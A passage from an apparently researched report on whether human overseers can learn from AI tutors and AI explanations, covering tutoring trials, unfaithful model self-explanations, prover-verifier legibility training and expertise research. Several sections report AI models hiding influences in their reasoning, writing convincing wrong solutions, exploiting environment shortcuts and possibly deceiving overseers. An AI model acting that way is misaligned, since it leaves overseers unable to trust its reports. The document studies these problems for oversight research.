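Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those with books, but 17% lower in the exam, a drop of about 0.2 standard deviations. The hints prevented nearly all of this harm. Pupils who had them scored more than twice as high in practice as those with books, but learned no more.

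The most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the chatbot answered this question correctly only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless think the main problem was that pupils used it as a crutch. They estimate that about two thirds of the drop would have remained if the chatbot had made no mistakes, although this remainder is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but pupils can still copy their answers.

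Unrestricted access doesn't always harm learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good performance. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read by themselves first.

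The difference may have arisen because the Turkish pupils' practice scores counted towards their grades, which gave them a reason to ask for answers. The university students gained nothing from the tutor unless they learned. An overseer facing a deadline, like the Turkish pupils, has a reason to ask for the answer, so an AI tutor should probably withhold its own verdict until the overseer has written one.

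### An AI tutor in university physics

The results were much better at Harvard, where Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a very well taught physics class in the autumn of 2023 (*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, 2025). The trial had 194 students, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Each student learned one topic with the AI tutor at home and another in class, where students worked on problems together and the lecturer gave feedback.

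Shimabukuro (2025) gives median test scores of 4.5 after the AI lessons and 3.5 after the classes, an advantage of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, depending on the method of calculation. The students took the tests right after the lessons, which covered introductory material, so the trial can't show how much they remembered later or whether the same approach works for advanced topics.

This AI tutor also had a lot of human help. The broadcaster KQED reports that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for his own class. It also had all the correct solutions, which it revealed one step at a time after encouraging students to try for themselves. The trial tested a good teacher's material in a new form, so it is weak evidence about what an AI can teach without such a teacher.

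### As good as an expert tutor?

The Harvard trial compared the AI with a class in which one lecturer taught many students, not with a private tutor. Pardos and Bhandari (2024) came closer to testing AI against human tutors in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, where 274 people saw mathematics hints from either ChatGPT or human tutors. Learning gains did not differ significantly between the groups, but a study this small can easily miss a real difference.

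*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger comparison in the summer of 2026, with 2,383 people, most of them students. Participants answered 27 questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test with new questions. The human tutors had either written GRE questions professionally or tutored for the exam for at least five years.

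After adjustment for starting scores, people with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than people who watched videos, and people with a human tutor gained 7.04 points more. The AI tutor's advantage over videos is between one and two extra correct answers, or about 0.3 standard deviations of the starting scores. That is close to the older average for tutoring on standardized tests and far below Bloom's two standard deviations.

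Northcutt and colleagues counted the two kinds of tutoring as equivalent only if any difference was smaller than 4.09 points, a quarter of the standard deviation of people's gains. The AI tutors met this standard, doing 0.58 points worse in the direct comparison, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points worse to 1.03 points better. The margin is generous, since 4.09 points is two thirds of the AI tutors' advantage over the videos. The confidence interval is more informative and suggests that the AI tutors were at worst a little less effective.

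The study is less conclusive than its size suggests, because only 140 of the sessions had a human tutor. It did not establish equivalence for verbal questions alone. It also had no group that only worked through practice problems, so some of the gain may have come from practice rather than tutoring. The second test came right after the lesson. Handshake AI paid for the research, and its parent company's platform supplied the participants.

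The AI tutors ranged from small open models to some of the strongest available at the time, and a session cost from about 7 cents to $21, but Northcutt and colleagues could not detect any difference in how much people learned from them. A more capable model may not teach any better when even the weaker ones know the material. For quantitative questions, larger gains were correlated with more correct practice, which was correlated with more messages from the student and faster replies from the tutor. This doesn't establish causation, but it fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from what the learner does.

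Cost is unlikely to matter much in oversight. Even the most expensive AI tutor cost far less than the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their safety researchers. A slower or more expensive tutor would be worth the money if it saved an overseer ten minutes.

### Learners who already know more

Few trials of AI tutors report results by prior knowledge. *AI Cosmos* (2026), from Tsinghua University in China, describes two small ones. Students all used the same language model, either as an ordinary chatbot, as a chatbot instructed to act as an expert teacher, or through AI Cosmos, a system in which the student works through a situation with several AI characters in different roles.

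In the first trial, 111 students prepared for a Chinese law exam. On a 100-point test, the average gain was 22.8 points with AI Cosmos, 18.5 with the AI teacher and 15.7 with the ordinary chatbot. Only the difference between AI Cosmos and the ordinary chatbot was statistically significant. The table divides the students by their score on the first test.

| Kind of help | Gain, lower first score | Gain, higher first score |
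|---|---|---|
| AI Cosmos | 28.4 | 14.5 |
| AI teacher | 26.0 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 21.8 | 10.6 |

Students who knew less did better with the AI teacher than with the ordinary chatbot, and students who knew more did slightly worse, as expertise reversal would predict. But the groups were small, and the differences between the two halves of the table could easily be due to chance. A follow-up four weeks later, with 18 students in each group, was too small to show whether the benefits lasted.

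The second trial taught competitive programming, and AI Cosmos also let students run and repair their own code as they learned. Of the 100 people who took the first test, 54 finished. A week after the lessons, they tried two new problems without help. The average score was 68.0 with AI Cosmos, 61.5 with the ordinary chatbot and 49.8 with the AI teacher, but these differences could also be due to chance. Students learning basic algorithms scored 31.4 points higher with AI Cosmos than with the AI teacher, and those on a more advanced course scored 10.5 points higher.

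Only two versions refused to write complete solutions: AI Cosmos, which had the highest average, and the AI teacher, which had the lowest. If the gap between them is real, withholding answers may be useful only when learners have another way to check their answers. Students with AI Cosmos could run their code and see what it did.

### What about practising surgeons?

Almost all the participants in tests of AI tutors in medicine have been students, though medicine would be a natural place to test these tutors on experienced professionals. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three randomized trials with 281 medical students who had no surgical experience. One of these trials, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, found that students practising brain tumour removal in a simulator performed better with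 feedback from an AI system than with instruction from a human expert. Even so, 22 of the 23 students in the AI group said they would prefer to have both kinds of instruction. Another of the three trials, with 124 students, found no significant difference between AI and human tutors.

A second review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, combined four studies with 268 participants. AI tutoring slightly improved experts' ratings of students' technique, but the reviewers had little confidence in this result. Students with AI tutors also reported more extraneous cognitive load. Outside surgery, in *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, medical students did better coursework with a chatbot (d = 0.71), but the benefit on a later memory test was uncertain.

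No trial seems to have tested an AI tutor on practising surgeons or physicians. An experienced surgeon already has a technique, and might find constant correction distracting or be right to ignore it. The system in the brain tumour trial scored students against the performance of skilled surgeons. Such a tutor can help a student approach the surgeons' level, but if a surgeon invented a better technique, the system might score it as a mistake.

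### When only the AI knows the material

An AI system that tutors an overseer on its own discovery would lack much of what made these tutors work. Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues argue in *On the Role of Domain Experts in Creating Effective Tutoring Systems* (2025) that tutoring software needs rules and a sequence of topics from human experts. In their example, a program that recognizes insects might explain that a picture shows a wasp because of the "pinched waist". An entomologist can use this explanation to check the program, but it teaches nothing to someone who doesn't know what a pinched waist looks like. An overseer has the same problem if the AI explains its method with a concept the overseer lacks, and the AI may not be able to put that concept into words.

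An AI tutor could rebuild some of the missing material. For example, it could order a proof's lemmas so that those that depend on nothing else come first. Knowledge of common mistakes is much harder to replace, because it comes from watching people learn. Teachers at the Turkish school knew what their pupils would get wrong, but no teacher has yet seen the mistakes people make with an AI's new idea. The first overseers to study the idea would therefore be taught least well, but a record of their mistakes could improve the lessons for everyone after them.

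### Who marks the answers?

The lack of an independent answer key is a more serious problem. Suppose an AI tutor writes a ten-question quiz on its own discovery and gets two of the answers wrong. An overseer who understands the material perfectly would score 80%. Under Burke's 90% rule, the tutor would then "correct" the overseer on those two questions and repeat the quiz until the overseer agreed. The procedure that helped Bloom's pupils would teach the overseer two mistakes, and the higher score would be mistaken for better understanding.

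Feedback remains useful if it comes from something other than the AI's opinion. Lean can check whether an overseer's own version of a proof step follows, and running a program on a test case shows whether it handles that case correctly. Overseers can also test their predictions against experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods for fixing faults in small models, and an overseer could read a few, predict which worked, and compare the predictions with the recorded scores. The AI tutor would choose the methods and ask the overseer to explain the predictions, but the answers would come from the experiments. The overseer would still learn only about what the benchmark measured.

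Of the things a tutor does, asking questions depends least on having an answer key. Asking an overseer why a step follows, or what would happen if the teacher and the model shared their mistakes, can be useful even if the tutor isn't sure of the answer. But someone or something still has to notice when the overseer gives a confident wrong answer. Having a different AI system ask the questions may help, because the system that made the discovery would then not also judge whether the overseer has understood it. Bowkis and colleagues warn, though, that models with similar training are likely to share mistakes.

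Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively while working on their short refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They are perhaps the closest real example of experts using an AI tutor to learn AI-discovered material. They already knew a great deal of complexity theory and could check each step of an argument themselves. No one can tell how long they would have needed without ChatGPT, or how they would have fared with a result they could not check.

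## Can an AI put what it has found into a form that people can learn?

A patient and inexpensive AI tutor is of little use if it can't express what it knows. Human experts often do a task well but describe it badly, and researchers have developed interviews that get better descriptions from them. AI systems have a further problem, because the method they describe may not be the one they used.

### What human experts leave out

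The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and called knowledge we can't put into words tacit. Most people can recognise a friend's face but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd. Experts build up tacit knowledge through practice, as steps they once had to think about become automatic.

In 2012 Richard Clark and colleagues measured how much experts leave out. They asked trauma surgeons to describe how to place an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, in the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who did this unaided left out nearly 70% of the decisions the procedure requires. These omissions matter most because a trainee can't tell from watching why the surgeon chose one action over another.

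Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interviews for recovering such steps. The interviewer first studies the subject, then takes the expert through the whole task, asking at each step how the expert knows when to start, what the alternatives are, what would make the expert choose differently, and what beginners get wrong. Ideally, several experts are interviewed separately and then correct a combined version. In Clark's study, a single surgeon interviewed this way gave a fuller and more accurate description than the surgeons who relied on recall. In 2013 Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined studies of training based on such interviews and found an average advantage of about 0.87 standard deviations over other training.

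Experts also misjudge which parts are hard. Mitchell Nathan and Kenneth Koedinger call this the expert blind spot. Many of the high-school teachers they studied expected students to find an equation such as 6x + 66 = 81.90 easier than a story problem about a waiter who works six hours, gets $66 in tips and goes home with $81.90. Students did better with the story because they could work backwards from the total without algebra. Middle-school teachers, who generally had less training in mathematics, made better predictions. An interview with an expert can recover a missing step, but someone has to watch learners to find out which steps are hard.

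### Does an AI describe what it did?

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a simple case in which an AI did not convey the method it had found. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimated the total, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study.

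Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn by itself how to do arithmetic. If so, Claude may have no access to the steps it took, whereas a surgeon usually recognises a forgotten step when an interviewer asks about it. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model computes its explanation separately, after the answer, and that this computation is not guaranteed to use whatever led to the answer.

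The same thing happens when models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the question. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and some researchers think such tests exaggerate the problem.

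There is also evidence that models' explanations are informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a true explanation of one decision should help an observer predict the next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

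gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they achieve a quarter of the possible improvement (0.05 ÷ 0.20 = 0.25). The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% on this measure. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from a different model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain information about the model that an outsider can't work out from its answers.

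But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved. An overseer who had learned the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue straight again.

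### When the mismatch matters

Claude inaccurately describes itself as carrying the 1 when it adds, but the method works, and a child could learn it from Claude's description. An explanation can teach something true about the subject even when it is false about the model. If an AI discovers a proof or a training method, the overseer can study the proof or the code, and how the AI came up with it may not matter.

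Whether an AI describes its own method accurately matters when the discovery is the AI's own judgement. AlphaZero's strength lies partly in how it evaluates positions, and no written proof sets that out. An AI system that is unusually good at choosing which experiments to run might describe a textbook strategy while following a better one. People who learned the textbook strategy would gain nothing new and would mispredict what the system does next.

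Cognitive task analysis might help here, but the interviewer can't simply trust the replies, because a model asked about a gap in its explanation may invent a plausible step to fill it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, warns that such self-reports can depend heavily on how the question is worded, and that a model trained to satisfy users may give explanations it predicts they will like.

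An interviewer does have one advantage with an AI system. The system can repeat the same decision hundreds of times under slightly different conditions, while a surgeon can't redo an operation from the same starting point. If the system gives low cost as its reason for choosing an experiment, the interviewer can raise the price and see whether the choice changes.

### Explanations that fit only the examples

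A model can also make mistakes when it explains another system's decision. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain the choices of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. For each of 100 positions from master games, they had Stockfish play on from its preferred move and from a weaker one. This produced good boards, where the advantage survived, and bad boards, where it was lost.

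A language model was given four good boards and four bad ones, and proposed up to three features that were present on the good boards and absent from the bad ones. It wrote each feature as a short program that returns yes or no for any board. The test used 24 new boards: eight good, eight bad and eight near misses. A near miss begins with Stockfish's preferred move but loses the advantage through a later mistake, so it looks much like a good board. A feature's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups, so a feature that misclassifies every near miss scores zero even if it classifies every other board correctly.

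Most of the features depended on details of the particular game. Claude Fable 5 proposed that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, and GPT-5.5 proposed that White had bishops on c1 and g2. Both descriptions fitted the boards the models had seen, but they also fitted every near miss. Boards from a single game share many accidental details, so it is easy to find a feature that separates eight of them without explaining why one side is better.

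Press and Golubev then tried a method called BinProp, which makes the model find general features before it explains any particular move. The model proposes a feature, and a computer checks how often it occurs in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. Being ahead in material, for instance, occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The method keeps a feature if the gap is more than one percentage point and the feature doesn't largely repeat another one. Otherwise, the model receives the reason for the rejection. After 100 rounds, the model has a list of tested features. To explain a move, BinProp picks the features that best combine general usefulness with a good fit to the case, and a language model puts them into words.

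| Model | Average score when asked directly | Average score with BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |

All eight models in the study improved in both chess and Go. Fable 5 had the lowest score when asked directly and the highest with BinProp, so it could evidently state general ideas but didn't when it had only eight boards to fit.

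These percentages are useful only for comparison. A program that tossed a coin for every board would get about half of each group right, and the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 35%, higher than anything in the table. Real features score lower because they often give the same answer for every board in a group, so many of them score zero. In a separate test, sets of features with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which line of play was better (a correlation of 0.66), which is better evidence that the score is meaningful.

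Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, but the uncertainty runs from 49% to 71%, so the preference could be due to chance. Nobody tested whether the explanations improved anyone's play. Many of BinProp's features were familiar, such as extra material or a pair of bishops, so the study doesn't show that the method can convey an idea new to masters.

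Near misses could also help overseers test an AI's explanations. Suppose an AI's explanation for why its training method works is that the strong model's early guesses are good. Before anyone learns this explanation, a researcher could look for near misses, where the guesses are just as good but the method fails. If there are many, the explanation describes the successful examples but doesn't identify the cause.

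### Teaching in conversation

The four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts through puzzles, without any explanation in words, but a puzzle can't respond when a player misunderstands it.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using conversation instead. Been Kim, who also worked on the AlphaZero study, and colleagues at Google DeepMind want the model to take the initiative in helping a person understand how it works. The model would use the person's replies to track what they know and have misunderstood, and to decide what to explain next. It would then turn its own knowledge into a series of explanations and exercises made for that person.

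Kim and colleagues choose the next exercise by drawing on the zone of proximal development, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for the tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. In Vygotsky's example, two ten-year-olds each solve problems at an eight-year-old's level on their own. With help, one reaches a twelve-year-old's level and the other a nine-year-old's. They would score the same on an ordinary test, though they are ready for different lessons.

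An AI tutor could look for what an overseer can learn with help by asking a question and adding hints only when the overseer gets stuck. If one hint is enough, the idea is within reach. If several hints make no difference, the tutor should look for an easier idea between what the overseer already knows and the one being taught. Some discoveries may need a very long chain of these intermediate ideas, and nobody knows whether such a chain always exists.

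People can use what they have just learned to understand a related idea. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) taught people without AI expertise how one AI system weighed factors such as blood pressure to predict heart disease, and then how a related system predicted diabetes. People understood the second system best when the lesson described how its weights differed from the first one's, though this also put more load on their working memory.

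Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduce a new concept under an invented name, and design puzzles that lead up to it. Their paper reports no measurements. They expect the method to be hard to evaluate because each person gets a different lesson, shaped by their replies. Language models could stand in for learners in early tests, but they may easily learn things that people find hard.

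They also say the approach depends on a cooperative model and may be the wrong tool for one that tries to deceive. A conversation shows only what the model discloses, so they think inspecting the network directly may be better for high-stakes safety questions. A detailed picture of what an overseer does and doesn't understand could even make deception easier, because the model could use it to pick false statements the overseer would miss.

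Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers would question a model while switching parts of its network on and off, so a deceptive model would have to keep its explanation consistent with the changes they observed. This requires researchers who can interpret those changes, and it too is only a proposal.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people and machines have different concepts, so human words fit machine concepts only roughly. They propose coining words for ideas found in AI systems, just as people coin words such as "doomscrolling" for useful ideas that take too long to describe each time. A good new word would also reduce the load on working memory, as the name "tame graph" does.

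Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this with Gemma, a small Google model. They added a made-up word to its vocabulary. Each training question asked for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and came with one answer that showed the intended quality, such as flattery, and one that didn't. Training adjusted only the list of numbers that represents the new word, until the word made Gemma produce answers with the intended quality.

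They then asked Gemma what the word meant. To check Gemma's description, they used it in place of the word and measured how much of the same behaviour it produced. In the table, 100% means the behaviour was as strong as in the training examples.

| Intended quality | New word | Written description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
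| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the written descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, though a second, stronger model had compiled them from Gemma's replies. Gemma had put the qualities into words after learning them only from examples, without ever seeing them described. An AI system would have to do the same to explain a concept that nobody has named.

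Some of Gemma's synonyms make no sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, and Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from about 43 sentences to 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, also gave much shorter answers, so both models treated "lack" as a request to be brief.

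A description can therefore pass this check without teaching a person anything, because the check measures whether a machine can act on the words. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test any human learners. They also chose qualities that people already understood, so they could tell whether a description was right. For a concept new to everyone, a human version of the check would give people the description and test whether they can sort new examples correctly.

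### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

AI developers can also train a model to write more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first tested what happens without such training by rewarding a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

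The remedy uses two models, a large prover that writes solutions and a much smaller verifier that judges them. Both train on problems with known answers. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Training then rewards the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it is randomly assigned a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it is assigned a "sneaky" role. In the next round, the verifier also trains on the sneaky solutions, so it becomes harder to fool, and the helpful prover has to write solutions in which a weak reader can tell good steps from bad.

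This training produces a prover whose solutions people can check. By the end of training, people judged its solutions about as accurately as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics but solved far fewer problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the clear prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

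Yegon Kim and Juho Lee tried to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver works out the solution, and a translator rewrites it for the verifier without changing the answer. In their experiment with small models, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in roughly the earlier way. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to read.

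The translator only has to reach the same answer as the solver, so its reasoning may be quite different from the solver's. An overseer can still use that reasoning to check the answer, and may even find it easier to learn from, but it doesn't show how the solver works. The translator must also keep the solver's wrong answers, which the checker then has to catch.

For superhuman systems, the gap in ability between writer and reader may be the biggest difficulty. In the 2024 experiments, training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier was ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a reader can be too weak to check some work, however clearly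 it is written, though they can't rule out that different settings would have helped.

The sneaky role also produced a model that is good at writing convincing mistakes. People caught fewer of these mistakes in later rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. None of the experiments measured whether anyone learned from a clear solution.

### Physics that nobody can follow

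Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions fairly soon that physicists can't understand. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable, because the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But Krenn thinks that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises these views from *MIT Technology Review*'s November excerpt of Grace Huckins's book *The Prediction Revolution*.

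Other physicists worry less about interpretability. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone quotes David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, who considers it more important that others can reproduce a result than that anyone can interpret the system behind it. That standard is reasonable for a prediction that other laboratories can test, but it helps less when someone has to decide whether a result will hold under conditions that no laboratory has tried.

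Krenn's hope depends on the pieces making sense one at a time, like steps that are each within a learner's reach. The excerpt also points out that science has no obvious equivalent of the chess puzzle, and that scientists, unlike chess players, have to explain their methods to colleagues. Computer simulations may come closest, because a physicist could predict the result of a simulated experiment and then run it. The simulation would have to be based on established physics, not the AI's own model.

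## Can overseers practise judging what nobody can yet grade?

A physicist who predicts the results of a few hundred simulated experiments and then runs them should get better at predicting, because each result shows whether the prediction was right. An overseer who approves an AI's work may never learn whether the decision was correct, and research on expertise suggests that practice without feedback does little good. Overseers can still practise on cases whose answers somebody knows, but all these cases differ from the real job in some way.

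### The violinists of West Berlin

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) reports a study of 30 violin students at a music academy in West Berlin. Professors named ten who might become international soloists and ten who were good but not quite as promising. The other ten came from a department that mostly trained music teachers. The students rated 22 activities by how much each improved their playing, and 27 of them gave practising alone the top mark. During a week in which they kept diaries, students in the two stronger groups practised alone for about 24 hours and the future teachers for about nine.

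Ericsson and colleagues use the term deliberate practice for activities designed specifically to improve performance. The task must suit what the learner already knows, and the learner must concentrate on improving, get immediate feedback, and repeat the same or similar tasks. Ideally a teacher diagnoses the errors and chooses the next task.

Doing a job is a poor substitute for practice because it offers few chances to work on any one weakness. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face five to 15 pitches, of which one or two test a particular weakness. The batter can face several hundred in the same time with a dedicated pitcher. Typesetters with around ten years in the trade still improved their performance by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks after their employer introduced a bonus. But even highly motivated people barely improve without adequate feedback, according to the same review.

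### How much does practice explain?

Ericsson and colleagues went further and claimed that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance, even among the best. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested this claim by combining 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They measured how much of the variance in performance, meaning the spread between people, the hours of practice could explain. This share is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 between hours and performance means that practice explains 25% of the variance. They later corrected their figures, as Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) report in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

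| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Less than 1% | 1% |

The last row looks discouraging for overseers, but it rests on only seven results from 321 people. It also doesn't measure how much practice helps. If 100 hours of training taught every member of a team to catch twice as many errors, practice would explain none of the differences between them, because they all did the same amount. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can produce huge gains in one person, citing a student who went from repeating seven random digits to repeating 79 after more than 200 hours of practice.

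The 2014 analysis also compared activities by how predictable they are. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Hours of practice seem to matter less when the same action can lead to different results.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, and the students didn't know the purpose of the study. The table shows the average hours of solitary practice by age 18.

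| Group | West Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The weakest group had again practised least, but the best violinists had not practised more than the good ones. Practice explained 26% of the variance, compared with 48% in the original study. Both samples were small, and the Cleveland students had entered far more competitions, so practice may matter less once everyone has done a lot of it.

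Ericsson replied that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had not measured deliberate practice. Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reserve the term for training in which a qualified teacher sets an individual goal and supplies an exercise with immediate feedback, and the learner repeatedly tries to reach the goal. They use "purposeful practice" for solitary work towards a goal without such a teacher, and "naïve practice" for merely doing the activity. When they kept only studies of deliberate or purposeful practice, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. The correction is large because people remember their practice hours badly. Ericsson and Harwell assume that these memories have a reliability of 0.6, where 1 would be perfect, and this alone raises 29% to about 48%.

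Ericsson was right that a lecture and a violin exercise are different kinds of practice, but his definition of deliberate practice changed over the years. Hambrick and colleagues show that it only sometimes required a teacher, and that he rejected 87 of the 88 studies in an earlier commentary, including some of his own that he had once cited as evidence for deliberate practice.

On the strict definition, overseers can't do deliberate practice on AI discoveries, because no teacher has a proven method for judging them. The Cleveland results suggest that this may not matter much, since teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance, no more than solitary practice of all kinds. But a trained violinist can hear a wrong note without a teacher. Ericsson and Harwell describe recordings of children aged seven to nine who couldn't recognise their own mistakes, and who played each piece through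 a few times and hardly improved. An overseer who can't tell a sound argument from a faulty one has the same problem.

### When experience can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied experts whose quick judgements were remarkably good. They expected to disagree, but in their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

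Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers later identified the signs the nurses used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since any public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price. Long-term political forecasters fail it too. In Philip Tetlock's research, highly experienced experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

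An environment can be regular even if individual outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, good players still lose hands, but better decisions win more money over many hands.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between. Each correct prediction seemed to confirm his skill, but the predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

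People can't rely on confidence to tell real skill from this kind of illusion. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is, even when the evidence is thin. Expertise is also uneven. An auditor may be very good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud, and feel equally sure about both.

### Does oversight meet these conditions?

Some of the cues an overseer relies on are stable. A step in a proof either follows or doesn't, and a training method that depends on a model's early guesses will tend to fail when those guesses are bad. Other cues may not last. When Anthropic's agents found shortcuts in their environment, researchers patched it, but the agents soon found new ones. Clumsy wording might reliably signal a weak argument in one model's output but not in the next model's. Training can also remove cues, as it did when a "sneaky"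 model learned to write wrong solutions that readers found convincing.

Missing feedback is the more common problem. Suppose an overseer reviews 120 proposals in a year, approves 100 and rejects 20. If nobody tries the rejected ones, the overseer never learns how many were good. If five of the approved ones have faults that don't show for years, they count as successes for now. The overseer's record looks perfect, so it gives them no reason to change their method.

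Fast feedback can mislead too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they supervise AI agents that write software. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some coped by treating passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Tests run within minutes, so a developer can soon learn which code will pass. But Dhanorkar and colleagues also cite research on AI-written repairs that pass their tests and still don't work. A developer who never heard about such failures would learn to trust the tests more each time code passed.

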